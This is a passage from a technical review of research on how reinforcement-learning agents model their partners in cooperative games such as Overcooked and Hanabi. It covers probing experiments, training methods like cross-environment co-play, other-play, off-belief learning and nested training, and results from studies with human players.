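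In the kitchen, a useful control would be to transplant the agent's memory of a different partner. Suppose the agent meets someone fast at serving while carrying its memory of someone fast at filling pots. If the transplanted memory affects its choices, the agent should start by assigning the newcomer to fill pots. A transplant that merely disturbed the agent's play would not produce this specific mistake. But the transplant would replace all 128 numbers at once, including any information about the kitchen and the last job assigned, so the experiment could show that the memory matters without showing that the record of speed does.

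Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a more targeted method in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to read where the agent would move, then added the probes' learned vectors to the agent's internal state so that it would represent a longer route as its plan. The agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of the test levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size.

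The same method would suit Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent well. Adding the vector for "slow at filling pots" should make the agent move a fast partner to serving. Because assigning a job is a single action, the experimenter could see the effect immediately instead of inferring it from a lower score.

Changing an agent's internal representation of its partner might not change its behavior much, though. An unreviewed blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, describes a small experiment with two agents that had to choose different corridors. Neither was told where the other was going. After five steps, a probe could identify the partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.903 (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about a third). Yet adding the probe's vector to the agent's internal state changed its next action only slightly and had no effect on its longer route.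 The author suggests that the vector that best predicts the partner's goal may not be the one that the rest of the network uses. The agents also shared one set of network weights, which the author considers a serious confound.

So an agent can hold information about its partner that an experimenter can read but not easily use to steer the agent. A successful intervention on Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent would be much stronger evidence than the probe results that it uses its partner's speed, though a failed one would not prove that it ignores that speed.

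### Speed compared with human judgements of competence

The partners in these experiments are much simpler than people. A slow partner makes the same choices as a fast one but pauses for longer, and its speed stays the same unless the experimenters replace it. It never gets tired, improves with practice or holds back, so the agent has no reason to distinguish ability from effort, as Xiang and colleagues found people do. According to the appendix, the accompanying videos show the agent generalising to new human collaborators, but the partners in those videos are simulated too.

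The agent also doesn't need to attribute beliefs to its partner. The partner works on whatever job the agent sets, so the agent can predict the partner's actions without considering what the partner thinks or wants. Mon-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people form much more complex models, including models of how others see them.

The study comes closest to the "same information" sense of match. A person who watched one of these partners for a few minutes would surely notice which job it did faster, and the probes suggest that the agent's memory contains something similar. But no people took part, so we don't know how accurately or how soon they would judge the two speeds. The "same behaviour" sense is also untested, because nobody compared the agent's expectations about its partner with a person's. The agent's assignments are consistent with the "same role" sense, but testing it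 would require both intervening on the hidden state and studying how people assign jobs to the same partners.

There is reason to expect a mismatch in the "same similarities" sense. The test set includes the partners $[0,8]$ and $[2,10]$, who are both better at filling pots than at the other job, by the same margin. An agent that only needs to choose their job could therefore represent them as nearly identical, but a person would probably see the first as very quick at one job and the second as rather slow at both. A test of representational similarity could check this.

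## CECP: reading an agent's estimate of a human partner's skill

Mon-Williams and colleagues found information about a partner's speed in their agents' memories, but all of the partners were simulated. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues, examines an agent's latent representation of its partner during play with people. Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens and also trains it to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. A probe on the agent's latent sorted the human partners by apparent skill, and the result loosely tracked their reported experience with Overcooked.

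### Self-play in many kitchens

CECP builds on cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. A CEC agent trains only with copies of itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. A program takes the walls from one of five original kitchens and places the onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random. It can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. The five original kitchens are never used in training.

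Jha and colleagues use a smaller game to explain why training in new kitchens should prepare an agent for new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. A pair that trains on one fixed grid settles on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. If the squares and starting points move every episode, a fixed route no longer works. CEC agents from separate training runs scored 0.931 together on a grid that none of them had seen, where a perfect response to the partner would have scored 0.955.

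In the human study, Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, to play 200-step games with several types of agent. Teams with a CEC agent scored significantly higher than teams with a fictitious co-play agent (p < 0.001), even though the fictitious co-play agent had trained in the kitchen where they played and the CEC agent had not. Teams with an E3T agent scored higher still. E3T trains agents through self-play in a single kitchen, but makes one player's actions partly random and adds a network that predicts the partner's actions.

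People nevertheless preferred the CEC agents. A version with extra training in the test kitchen got better ratings than both E3T and fictitious co-play (p < 0.01 for each), and the ordinary CEC agent collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues think CEC agents lose points by adapting to people with poor strategies.

Jha and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens by training E3T across many kitchens, with mixed results. In the five original kitchens, its cross-play score was 28.2, compared with 130.5 for CEC. On 100 newly generated kitchens, it scored 58.1, compared with 41.7 for CEC agents that had extra practice in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues suspect that random partners in changing kitchens made training too noisy, and that the combination needs a larger network and more time.

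### CECP's two stages of training

CECP also combines the two kinds of variety, but trains the partners first:

1. Train several agents separately in self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC, and save each at an early, a middle and a late stage of training.
2. Train a new agent to cook with six of these partners at all three stages, again across generated kitchens. Two more partners are kept for testing.

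As in fictitious co-play, the earlier versions provide weaker partners. The new agent has three parts. A recurrent encoder turns the history of observations, $\tau_{0:t}$, into a latent $z$. A policy head chooses the agent's action from $z$ and learns from the game's reward. A prediction head takes $z$ and the chosen action $a_t$ and outputs the next state of the kitchen, $s_{t+1}$. Since both heads use the same latent, any information about the partner that $z$ contains to predict the next state is also available to the policy head.

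Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners differed. For each situation, they took the entropy of the partners' averaged action probabilities and subtracted the average entropy of the individual partners' probabilities. The result is zero if all partners have the same probabilities, even if they all act at random, and large if each partner is predictable but they do different things. The table gives averages over the five original kitchens and the smallest difference between any two partners in any kitchen. MEP and CoMeDi are methods designed to make training partners differ.

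| Method | Average difference in the population | Smallest difference between two partners |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP's partners have distinct conventions. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. But on average they differ slightly less than the partners in the other three populations. So if CECP cooperates better than the other three methods, the reason is unlikely to be a wider range of strategies within each kitchen. The variety of kitchens or the prediction loss is a more likely explanation.

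### Why predicting the kitchen involves the partner

The prediction loss has no term for the partner. The argument that it should still teach an agent about its partner comes from *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to get novice agents to learn from experts in the same environment. A novice that has not yet earned any reward learns almost nothing from watching an expert open a door, because its updates depend on reward. If it also has to predict the next state, the open door produces a prediction error that it can learn from.

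In Overcooked, the next state depends on the current state and both cooks' actions, and the rules involve no chance. Let $b$ be the partner's action, $h_t$ the history so far and $T$ the rules of the kitchen. Then

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{b\,:\,T(s_t,a_t,b)=s_{t+1}}P(b\mid h_t)$$

The prediction head is given the agent's own action, so it only has to predict what the partner will do. No one has to label which object in the kitchen is the partner, whereas PIP needed the partner's true positions and actions as labels.

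An example with invented numbers shows why skill might end up in the latent. Suppose the partner is holding an onion and facing a pot. A late-stage partner drops the onion in on the next step with probability 0.9 and an early-stage partner with probability 0.3, and the agent meets both equally often. If $z$ doesn't distinguish between them, the best prediction is 0.6, and the expected squared error is 0.24. If $z$ does, the network can predict 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, and the expected error falls to 0.15.

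However, this loss only rewards information that helps predict the partner's next move. The partner's position, direction and cargo are visible, and they are often enough to predict that move without any record of the past. A plan or a mistaken belief doesn't affect the loss until it affects the partner's actions.

Learning to predict others also doesn't guarantee better play. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) added a prediction loss, based on one by Ndousse and colleagues, to agents in a different game. The agents learned to predict roughly where others would move, but in almost all cases they did worse than agents without the loss. In CECP, the prediction loss improved performance, though Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

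### The games with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72. After a tutorial, each person was randomly assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring and played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods. For each game, the researchers picked one of eight agents trained with that method, so that the result would not depend on a single lucky training run.

After each game, participants used five-point scales to rate how well the agent coordinated, how much they enjoyed the game, and whether the agent adapted to them, behaved consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way or was frustrating. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for human-AI collaboration under this protocol.

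CECP differs from CEC in both its varied partners and its prediction loss. Varied partners alone were enough to help fictitious co-play, so a good result for CECP does not show that its partner latent was responsible. The evidence about the latent comes from separate analyses.

### Predicting where people will move

In the first analysis, Zhang and colleagues used the prediction head to find which way the agent expected its partner to move. The predictions were right more often than chance for both simulated and human partners, although CECP had trained only with simulated ones.

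How impressive this is depends on what counts as chance. People in real-time games spend much of their time standing still. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that people in the TALENTS experiments typically took three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten. At that pace, always predicting that the person will stay put would be right at least 60% of the time, while guessing evenly among staying put and the four directions would be right 20% of the time. Beating the first baseline would be much better evidence of a partner model. The measure also counts some of the most informative actions as standing still, because a cook doesn't change squares when dropping an onion into a pot.

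CECP predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled partners are easier to predict, and research on chess makes this plausible. *Chessformer* (2026) describes networks that predict which move a human player will make. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, probably because their play is inconsistent, while the limit appears to be much higher for strong players.

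Accurate predictions could also cause higher scores. The team shares one score, so an agent that happens to predict a mediocre player well may keep out of that person's way and raise their score. Or skilled people may behave more like the late-stage agents CECP trained with. Comparing prediction accuracy with the scores people earned when playing with other agents would help separate these explanations, since CECP's predictions could not have affected those games.

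### Reading skill from the latent

The second analysis tested whether the latent $z$ encoded the partner's stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had a CECP agent play 20 games with each partner and recorded $z$ at every step. For each time step, they trained a linear classifier to label the partner as early, middle or late from $z$. In an example agent, the classifiers' accuracy was consistently above chance and rose during the game. Classifiers trained on the hidden layer of a CEC agent showed no such pattern.

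The comparison with CEC suggests that not every recurrent agent that plays Overcooked contains the information, but it does not show whether the prediction loss caused this difference. CEC agents train without a separate population of partners, so training with varied partners might be enough to produce the information in CECP. Mon-Williams and colleagues found information about speed in agents trained without any prediction loss. A CECP agent trained with the same partners but no prediction head would be a better comparison.

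The classifier might also be detecting the state of the kitchen. A weak partner leaves the pots emptier, and $z$ has to record their contents to predict the next state. A CEC agent isn't trained to predict the next state and can discard details that don't affect its actions, so its poor result doesn't rule this out. Training the same classifier on the visible kitchen alone would show how much the latent adds.

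Zhang and colleagues then applied these classifiers, which had been trained only on games with simulated cooks, to the agent's latents from games with people. The classifiers labelled each person as an early-, middle- or late-stage partner. Before the experiment, participants had rated their familiarity with the Overcooked video game from 1 to 5, and those labelled late-stage reported the most experience on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship as loose.

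### Choosing between two pots

If the agent uses its estimate of skill, it should act differently with weak and strong partners in the same situation. In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the top pot has two of the three onions it needs, and the right-hand pot has one.

With a late-stage partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the closer, right-hand pot. Both pots then need one more onion, so if each cook brings one, two soups start cooking. With an early-stage partner, the agent tends to fill the top pot, which starts one soup immediately. This is sensible because a weak partner may never bring the missing onion, and the agent would then have to make another trip before anything cooked.

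To find out whether such differences were common, Zhang and colleagues collected 8,000 games with simulated partners. They looked at situations that the agent had met more than ten times with partners at each stage, leaving out the first ten steps of each game. For each situation $s$, they calculated the mutual information between the agent's action $A$ and the partner's stage $K$:

$$I(A;K\mid s)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid s,k)\,\|\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)\big)$$

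Here $\pi(a\mid s,k)$ is how often the agent takes each action with partners at stage $k$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average over the three stages. The mutual information is zero if the partner's stage makes no difference to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent uses the nearer pot with probability 0.8 with late-stage partners, 0.5 with middle-stage partners and 0.2 with early-stage partners, and otherwise goes up. The mutual information is then about 0.13 nats. If each stage always led to a different action, it would be $\ln 3\approx1.10$ nats.

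In all five kitchens, the average was significantly higher than with the stage labels shuffled among the games (p < 0.001 for every agent). Because the comparison holds the current state fixed, the difference must come from what the agent remembers. This is fairly good evidence for a match in the "same role" sense, and it shows more than a probe could.

But the agent's memory holds more than its partner's skill. With a weak partner, the agent may have spent most of the game filling the top pot alone and may be continuing that routine. Researchers could test this by shifting $z$ from the region typical of early-stage partners to the region typical of late-stage partners, without changing the rest of the game. If the agent then switched to the right-hand pot, that would show that its choice depends on the information the classifier uses to estimate skill.

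### What the skill estimate measures in people

The strongest claim about people relies on one question about their familiarity with a video game. Experience is not the same as skill, and the experiment used a simplified version of the game. Each person also played only one game with CECP, so the analysis has at most 73 human games to divide among three categories. Even if the latent tracked skill very well, we would expect little more than a loose relationship with such a coarse measure.

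The study already contains a better measure of skill. Every participant played five other games in the same kitchen, each with an agent from a different method, and CECP observed none of those games. If the people CECP labelled late-stage also scored higher in them, the case that it really estimates skill would be much stronger.

A more basic problem is that half-trained agents may not resemble novice people. An early-stage agent may not have learned what a pot is for. A human novice knows this from the tutorial but may press the wrong key or decide slowly. The classifier has to give every partner one of its three labels, even a person who resembles none of the agents it was trained on. TALENTS reports a related limit on its latent, which generalises only to teammates who behave somewhat like those in the training data.

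Evidence from chess suggests that partly trained agents may not play like weaker people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of Leela, a neural-network chess engine, at different points in its training. Each version matched players of different strengths about equally well, so the weaker versions did not match weaker players best. One version chose the same move as the human 40% of the time whether the player was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, even though a 1900-rated player would nearly always beat an 1100-rated one. Partly trained agents may resemble weak human players more closely in a kitchen than in chess, because slow or aimless movement looks much the same in agents and people.

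The latent may also track how predictable a partner is. Late-stage agents are probably more consistent than early-stage ones, so a classifier trained on both could separate them by consistency alone. Some people predictably carry plates to the wrong counter, and some skilled people improvise in ways that are hard to predict. CECP's classifications of these people would reveal more about what the latent tracks than an average over all participants.

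Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent captures a broad level of skill rather than a particular partner's intentions. In theory-of-mind terms, this is mainly information about ability. They also note that $z$ mixes information about the partner and the kitchen, and suggest separating the two, much as Leroy-Stone proposes.

A close correlation between the latent and players' real skill would show that the agent's estimates are accurate, but not that they match human judgement. To test for a match, researchers would have to show recordings of these games to other people, ask them how skilled each player seemed, and check whether CECP's estimates were wrong in the same ways, such as rating a cautious expert as a beginner.

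## Hanabi and nested training: partners who reason about the agent

CECP's latent encodes an estimate of the partner's skill, but its training doesn't require it to represent what the partner thinks of the agent. People do form views of the agents they play with. Carroll and colleagues' participants, for example, learned which route a self-play agent took and kept out of its way. An agent can get through most Overcooked kitchens without considering what its partner thinks of it. In Hanabi, it has to give hints, and a hint helps only if the other player interprets it as the giver expected.

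### Reading a hint

A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

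Because the players see different cards, each has to consider what the other knows. If Bob discards the only green 5, Alice shouldn't conclude that he thought it was worthless, since he couldn't see it. But Bob can see Alice's cards when he gives her a hint about them.

Suppose nobody has played a card yet, so only 1s are playable, and Bob holds no green cards. He tells Alice that only her leftmost card is green. Taken literally, the hint gives her just the colour. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 0.3. But if the two players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the card must be a 1 and Alice should play it.

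Both readings are cases of Bayes' rule. If Bob would give this hint with probability $q_1$ when the card is a 1 and $q_0$ when it isn't, then

$$P(\text{playable}\mid\text{hint})=\frac{0.3\,q_1}{0.3\,q_1+0.7\,q_0}$$

The literal reading assumes $q_1=q_0$, and the convention sets $q_0=0$. Two strangers would probably be somewhere in between. Bob has few hints and wants to help, so Alice might guess that $q_1=0.8$ and $q_0=0.1$, which gives 0.77. Her reasoning resembles that of the people who watched Baker and colleagues' hungry student, but Bob, unlike the student, was trying to communicate and chose his hint with Alice's interpretation in mind.

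### Other-play and the conventions it misses

The hint conventions that agents form in self-play don't work with partners the agents didn't train with. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learned agents from separate training runs, they scored barely above zero.

Other-play, the method that solved the lever game, prevents some of these conventions. It trains a pair of policies to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

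where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and $\phi$ is one of them, chosen at random. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. If one player's "blue" reaches the other as "green" in one game and "red" in the next, no colour can acquire a private meaning.

When Hu and colleagues tested this with people, participants averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent they picked had a good cross-play score of 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Agents built in almost the same way may share habits that no human has, so a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with people.

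Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and some conventions don't depend on any symmetry. Colours can be swapped with one another but not with ranks, so the rule "if I name a rank, play that card" stays the same however the colours are relabelled. Other-play agents consistently settle on this rule. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) found that they averaged 22.81 points with a partner that followed the same rule, but only 4.05 with one that used colour hints to signal which card to play.

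### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning deals with the problem by settling in advance how an agent should interpret its partner's actions. The designer chooses a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, and the agent reads every past action as if $\pi_0$ had chosen it. The agent expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from then on. If $h_i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done so far, the value of that player's position is

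$$V(h_i)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_i,\pi_0)\,V_{\pi_1}(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and $P(h\mid h_i,\pi_0)$ is the probability the player should assign to $h$ if everyone has followed $\pi_0$. $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the team's expected score from $h$ onward if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ acts at random. A random player is equally likely to say "green" whether or not the card is playable, so $q_1=q_0$ and the agent reads the hint literally. It still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to use the facts sensibly.

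A small game shows why past and future play need separate assumptions. At first, only Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog. Bob can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

Self-play agents use the bulb to signal which pet it is. They score 10 with their own partner, but with partners from other training runs they score −10 about half the time, because the bulb may mean "cat" to one player and "dog" to the other. An older approach, k-level reasoning, trains the first level as the best response to a random partner. That agent ends the game for 1 point, because showing the pet to a partner who guesses at random doesn't help. Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier to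 show the pet, and score 5 with every partner trained the same way.

Hu and colleagues prove that for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's actions, there is only one possible $\pi_1$. Agents trained separately should therefore be compatible, although in practice training errors make the higher levels diverge somewhat.

To add a level, the researchers repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent assumes that a level-1 player gave the hint, and level-1 players tend to share useful facts. The agent can also learn from what its partner doesn't do, since a partner who passes up a move that looks good has probably seen a reason against it.

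The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for games with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate recorded human play.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained copies | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
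| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent scores nearly 21 points without any conventions. It knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Agents at higher levels play more cards based on what a hint implies, and the level-4 agent comes closest to Clone Bot in this respect.

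Most of the improvement with Clone Bot comes from the second level, and further levels don't help with every partner. Off-belief agents did best at level 2 (15.99) with the partner that used rank hints to mean "play", and their score dropped to 14.46 by level 4. They kept improving with the partner that used colour hints, up to 21.78. The extra levels seem to bring back a convention that favours colour. In three-player Hanabi, level 2 did best with Clone Bot.

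The k-level scores in the table may understate how well the approach can perform. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that k-level training becomes competitive, including with a human-like partner, if all levels train at the same time instead of one after another.

### Why people's ratings differ from scores

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reported that learned agents had moved slightly ahead of hand-written ones, but that people still considered the hand-written ones better teammates. That year, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. People rated the other-play agent poorly even though it did very well with other AI agents. The comparison left open whether people would prefer any learned partner to a rule-based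 one.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested this in a much larger experiment. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both as teammates. The ratings covered trust, predictability, and whether the person and the agent understood each other's intentions. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents. The other-play agent's ratings were again low and similar to SmartBot's, although it had the best average score with a pool of unrelated AI agents.

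Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, yet the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that played at random. Without the random agent, the agents' average scores with unrelated AI partners did not correlate significantly with the ratings.

The ratings seem to depend heavily on individual moves that look senseless. Participants could press a button to mark a move as questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. To recognise such a mistake, a person has to track what information the agent has about its own hand. A team can recover from a wasted turn and still score well, but the person may no longer trust the agent's hints.

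Siu and colleagues also calculate that agents that discard a known playable card one percentage point more often get ratings 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. This figure is less secure because the experiment had only seven agents apart from the random one, and none made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time. A difference of a full percentage point is therefore larger than any observed among those seven.

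### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Experiments with hundreds of people are expensive, and for years each research group built its own human proxy and kept it private. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared set of proxies. Researchers register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet, without access to the underlying neural networks.

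To build the two-player proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues first trained networks to imitate the players in 101,096 recorded games. In self-play, these imitators scored zero in 11% to 18% of games because they played badly in unfamiliar positions. The researchers then trained them further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original imitators' choices. The finished proxies averaged about 23 points in self-play and almost never scored zero. Their most probable move matched the human's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did.

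The next table gives the agents' average scores with the two-player proxies. The last column shows how poorly each agent's choices match moves that people made in other games, so a lower number means more human-like play. The third and sixth agents learned from 1,858 games that the researchers released.

| Agent | Score with proxies | Mismatch with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 0.54 |
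| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitator | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |

Off-belief learning did best of the methods tested, without using any human data. Fictitious co-play, which had worked well with people in Overcooked, did much worse.

The two columns also rank the agents differently. The imitator typically assigned a probability of about 0.42 to the move a person had made, but it usually lost the game. The agent trained to play well with an imitator typically assigned those moves a probability of about 1 in 50,000, and it came second. Part of that mismatch arises because agents trained on reward often put nearly all their probability on a single move. Even so, an agent evidently doesn't need to play like people to work with their imitators.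 The mismatch concerns the agent's own moves, so it doesn't measure how well the agent predicts its partner's.

The recorded players all used the published conventions of an online Hanabi community, in various combinations, so these proxies do not represent beginners meeting for the first time. Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies against recordings of people, but say that the ultimate validation, games between people and the proxies, remains to be done.

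*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired agents with real players, without revealing which partners were human. Two agents that learned from human games outscored experts with over 500 hours of experience when each played with a varied group of strangers. With expert partners, the experts scored higher than the agents, although there were few games of each kind. Experts may share subtle conventions that the agents had not fully learned.

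### Interactive POMDPs

A proxy in the challenge can respond to unexpected moves, but its network doesn't change between games. People may change their strategy after a few games, and this can make coordination harder, especially if the agent is adapting too. Similarly, two people who meet in a corridor sometimes both step left, then both step right. Researchers call the general problem mutual adaptation.

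The interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, is a formal description of such situations. In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each state that might be the true one. The interactive version adds the other player's model to the state. For agent $i$ at level $\ell$, the interactive state is a member of

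$$\mathcal{IS}_{i,\ell}=S\times M_{j,\ell-1}$$

where $S$ is the set of states of the environment and $M_{j,\ell-1}$ is the set of possible models of player $j$. Each model consists of a belief and a policy, $m_j=\langle b_j,\hat\pi_j\rangle$. The belief $b_j$ can itself include a model of agent $i$, one level down.

A level-0 player considers only the environment. A level-1 player also considers what a level-0 partner might be doing, such as making tomato salad. A level-2 player considers what a level-1 partner believes. For instance, the partner may be unsure which salad the player has chosen and be waiting to find out.

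Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. Suppose a level-1 cook assigns a probability to each of three recipes the agent might be making, in steps of one tenth. There are 66 ways to do this. A level-2 agent would need a probability for each of these 66 assignments paired with each possible state of the kitchen, and would have to update them all after every move.

### Nested training

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, approximate level-2 reasoning by training agents in stages:

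1. Write simple level-0 cooks, each of which makes one recipe and ignores its partner.
2. Train several level-1 cooks with the level-0 cooks, whose behaviour stays fixed. The level-1 cooks learn to find out what their partner is making and join in.
3. Freeze the level-1 cooks and train the level-2 agent with them.

The level-2 agent uses a recurrent network to compress the history of play into a partner latent $z_t$, then chooses its actions from $z_t$ and what it currently sees. It never calculates a belief about a belief. Reward alone shapes $z_t$, as in Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents.

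Freezing the lower level is meant to prevent private signals, because a frozen partner can't learn a new signal along with the agent. *NestRL* (2026), a later, longer version of the paper, compares this with training both cooks together. The jointly trained cooks succeeded in every episode with their own partners but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other runs.

The task is a version of Overcooked with a divider down the middle of the kitchen. Each of the three salads needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks fail if they choose different salads. They can't talk, but they play five episodes in a row together. In the first version of the paper, the level-2 agent succeeded in 90% of episodes with eight unfamiliar level-1 partners, compared with 57.5% for the next best agent. The partners were all simulated, and the researchers left tests with people for later.

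The longer version also includes other designs trained with adaptive partners, to separate the effect of the partners from that of the network. The table shows success rates with unfamiliar level-1 cooks.

| Design | Trained with level-0 cooks | Trained with level-1 cooks |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE, which learns to identify its training partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist, which has no separate partner latent | 53% | 87% |
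| LIAM, which predicts the partner's observations and actions | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX, a version of LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI, which learns from the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

Every design did better after training with level-1 cooks, including the one with no separate partner latent. The training partners seem to matter more than how the agent represents them. But each design had its own set of level-1 test partners, so small differences between rows mean little. The same procedure also produced both the training and test partners, from different random starting points, which favours the agents in the last column.

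### Leading, following and playing with people

The level-1 cooks usually waited until their partner had committed to a salad. The level-2 agent learned to exploit this by committing first in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. This looks like second-order reasoning, with the agent acting early because its partner is waiting to learn its intention, but the much simpler rule "pick a salad at once and stick to it" would work just as well with partners who always follow.

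That rule doesn't work in a harder version of the task, which has six salads and partners who can each make only two of them. The NestRL agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, while the other designs, trained only with level-0 cooks, managed 28% to 41%. A language-model agent built on GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of episodes in the easier version, where any partner could follow its lead, but in only 33% in the harder one, where it first had to find out what the partner could make.

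Biswas and colleagues describe the NestRL agent as probing its partner by picking up an ingredient, watching the reaction, and often switching if the partner can't use it. But switching accounts for few of the agent's successes. Its first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes, and when it switched after an unsuitable first choice, it succeeded only 21% of the time. An agent that guessed among the three types of partner in the first episode and remembered the answer for the other four would also start correctly in 87% of episodes. The NestRL agent may therefore rely mainly on remembering what its partner can make, which is information about the partner's ability rather than its beliefs.

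In the longer version, 25 people played the three-salad game for two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents, NestRL and PACE. Teams with NestRL delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). The NestRL teams also improved during a round, while the PACE teams stayed about the same. Participants rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE.

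This is encouraging because people weren't part of the training. But the PACE agent had trained only with level-0 cooks. A version of PACE trained with level-1 cooks, which did as well as NestRL in simulation, would have shown whether the NestRL design itself helps. And since every participant could make all three salads, people might have done well with any agent that chose quickly and let them follow.

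### Levels of training and human depth of reasoning

Off-belief learning and nested training both use few levels, which fits what their designers report about people. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason only a few levels deep, and less deeply when they expect inexperienced partners. Biswas and colleagues state that people rarely model beliefs beyond two levels. One of the two works they cite is a 1985 study of children aged 5 to 10, which can show when children learn to reason about beliefs about beliefs but is weak evidence of a limit in adults.

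The numbers are also similar partly because of how the levels are labelled. Siu and colleagues compare level 2 of off-belief learning to first-level theory of mind, whereas in nested training level 1 counts as first-order reasoning. In both methods, the level is the number of earlier rounds of training. It doesn't show that the agent represents that many layers of belief during a game, and neither study probed its agents for them.

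An agent with a fixed level also can't adjust to its partner as people can. An experienced Hanabi player can read a beginner's hint literally and an expert's by convention, and can reassess the partner's experience after one strange discard. A level-4 off-belief agent reads every partner's hints as if a level-3 agent had given them, without estimating how deeply that partner is thinking.

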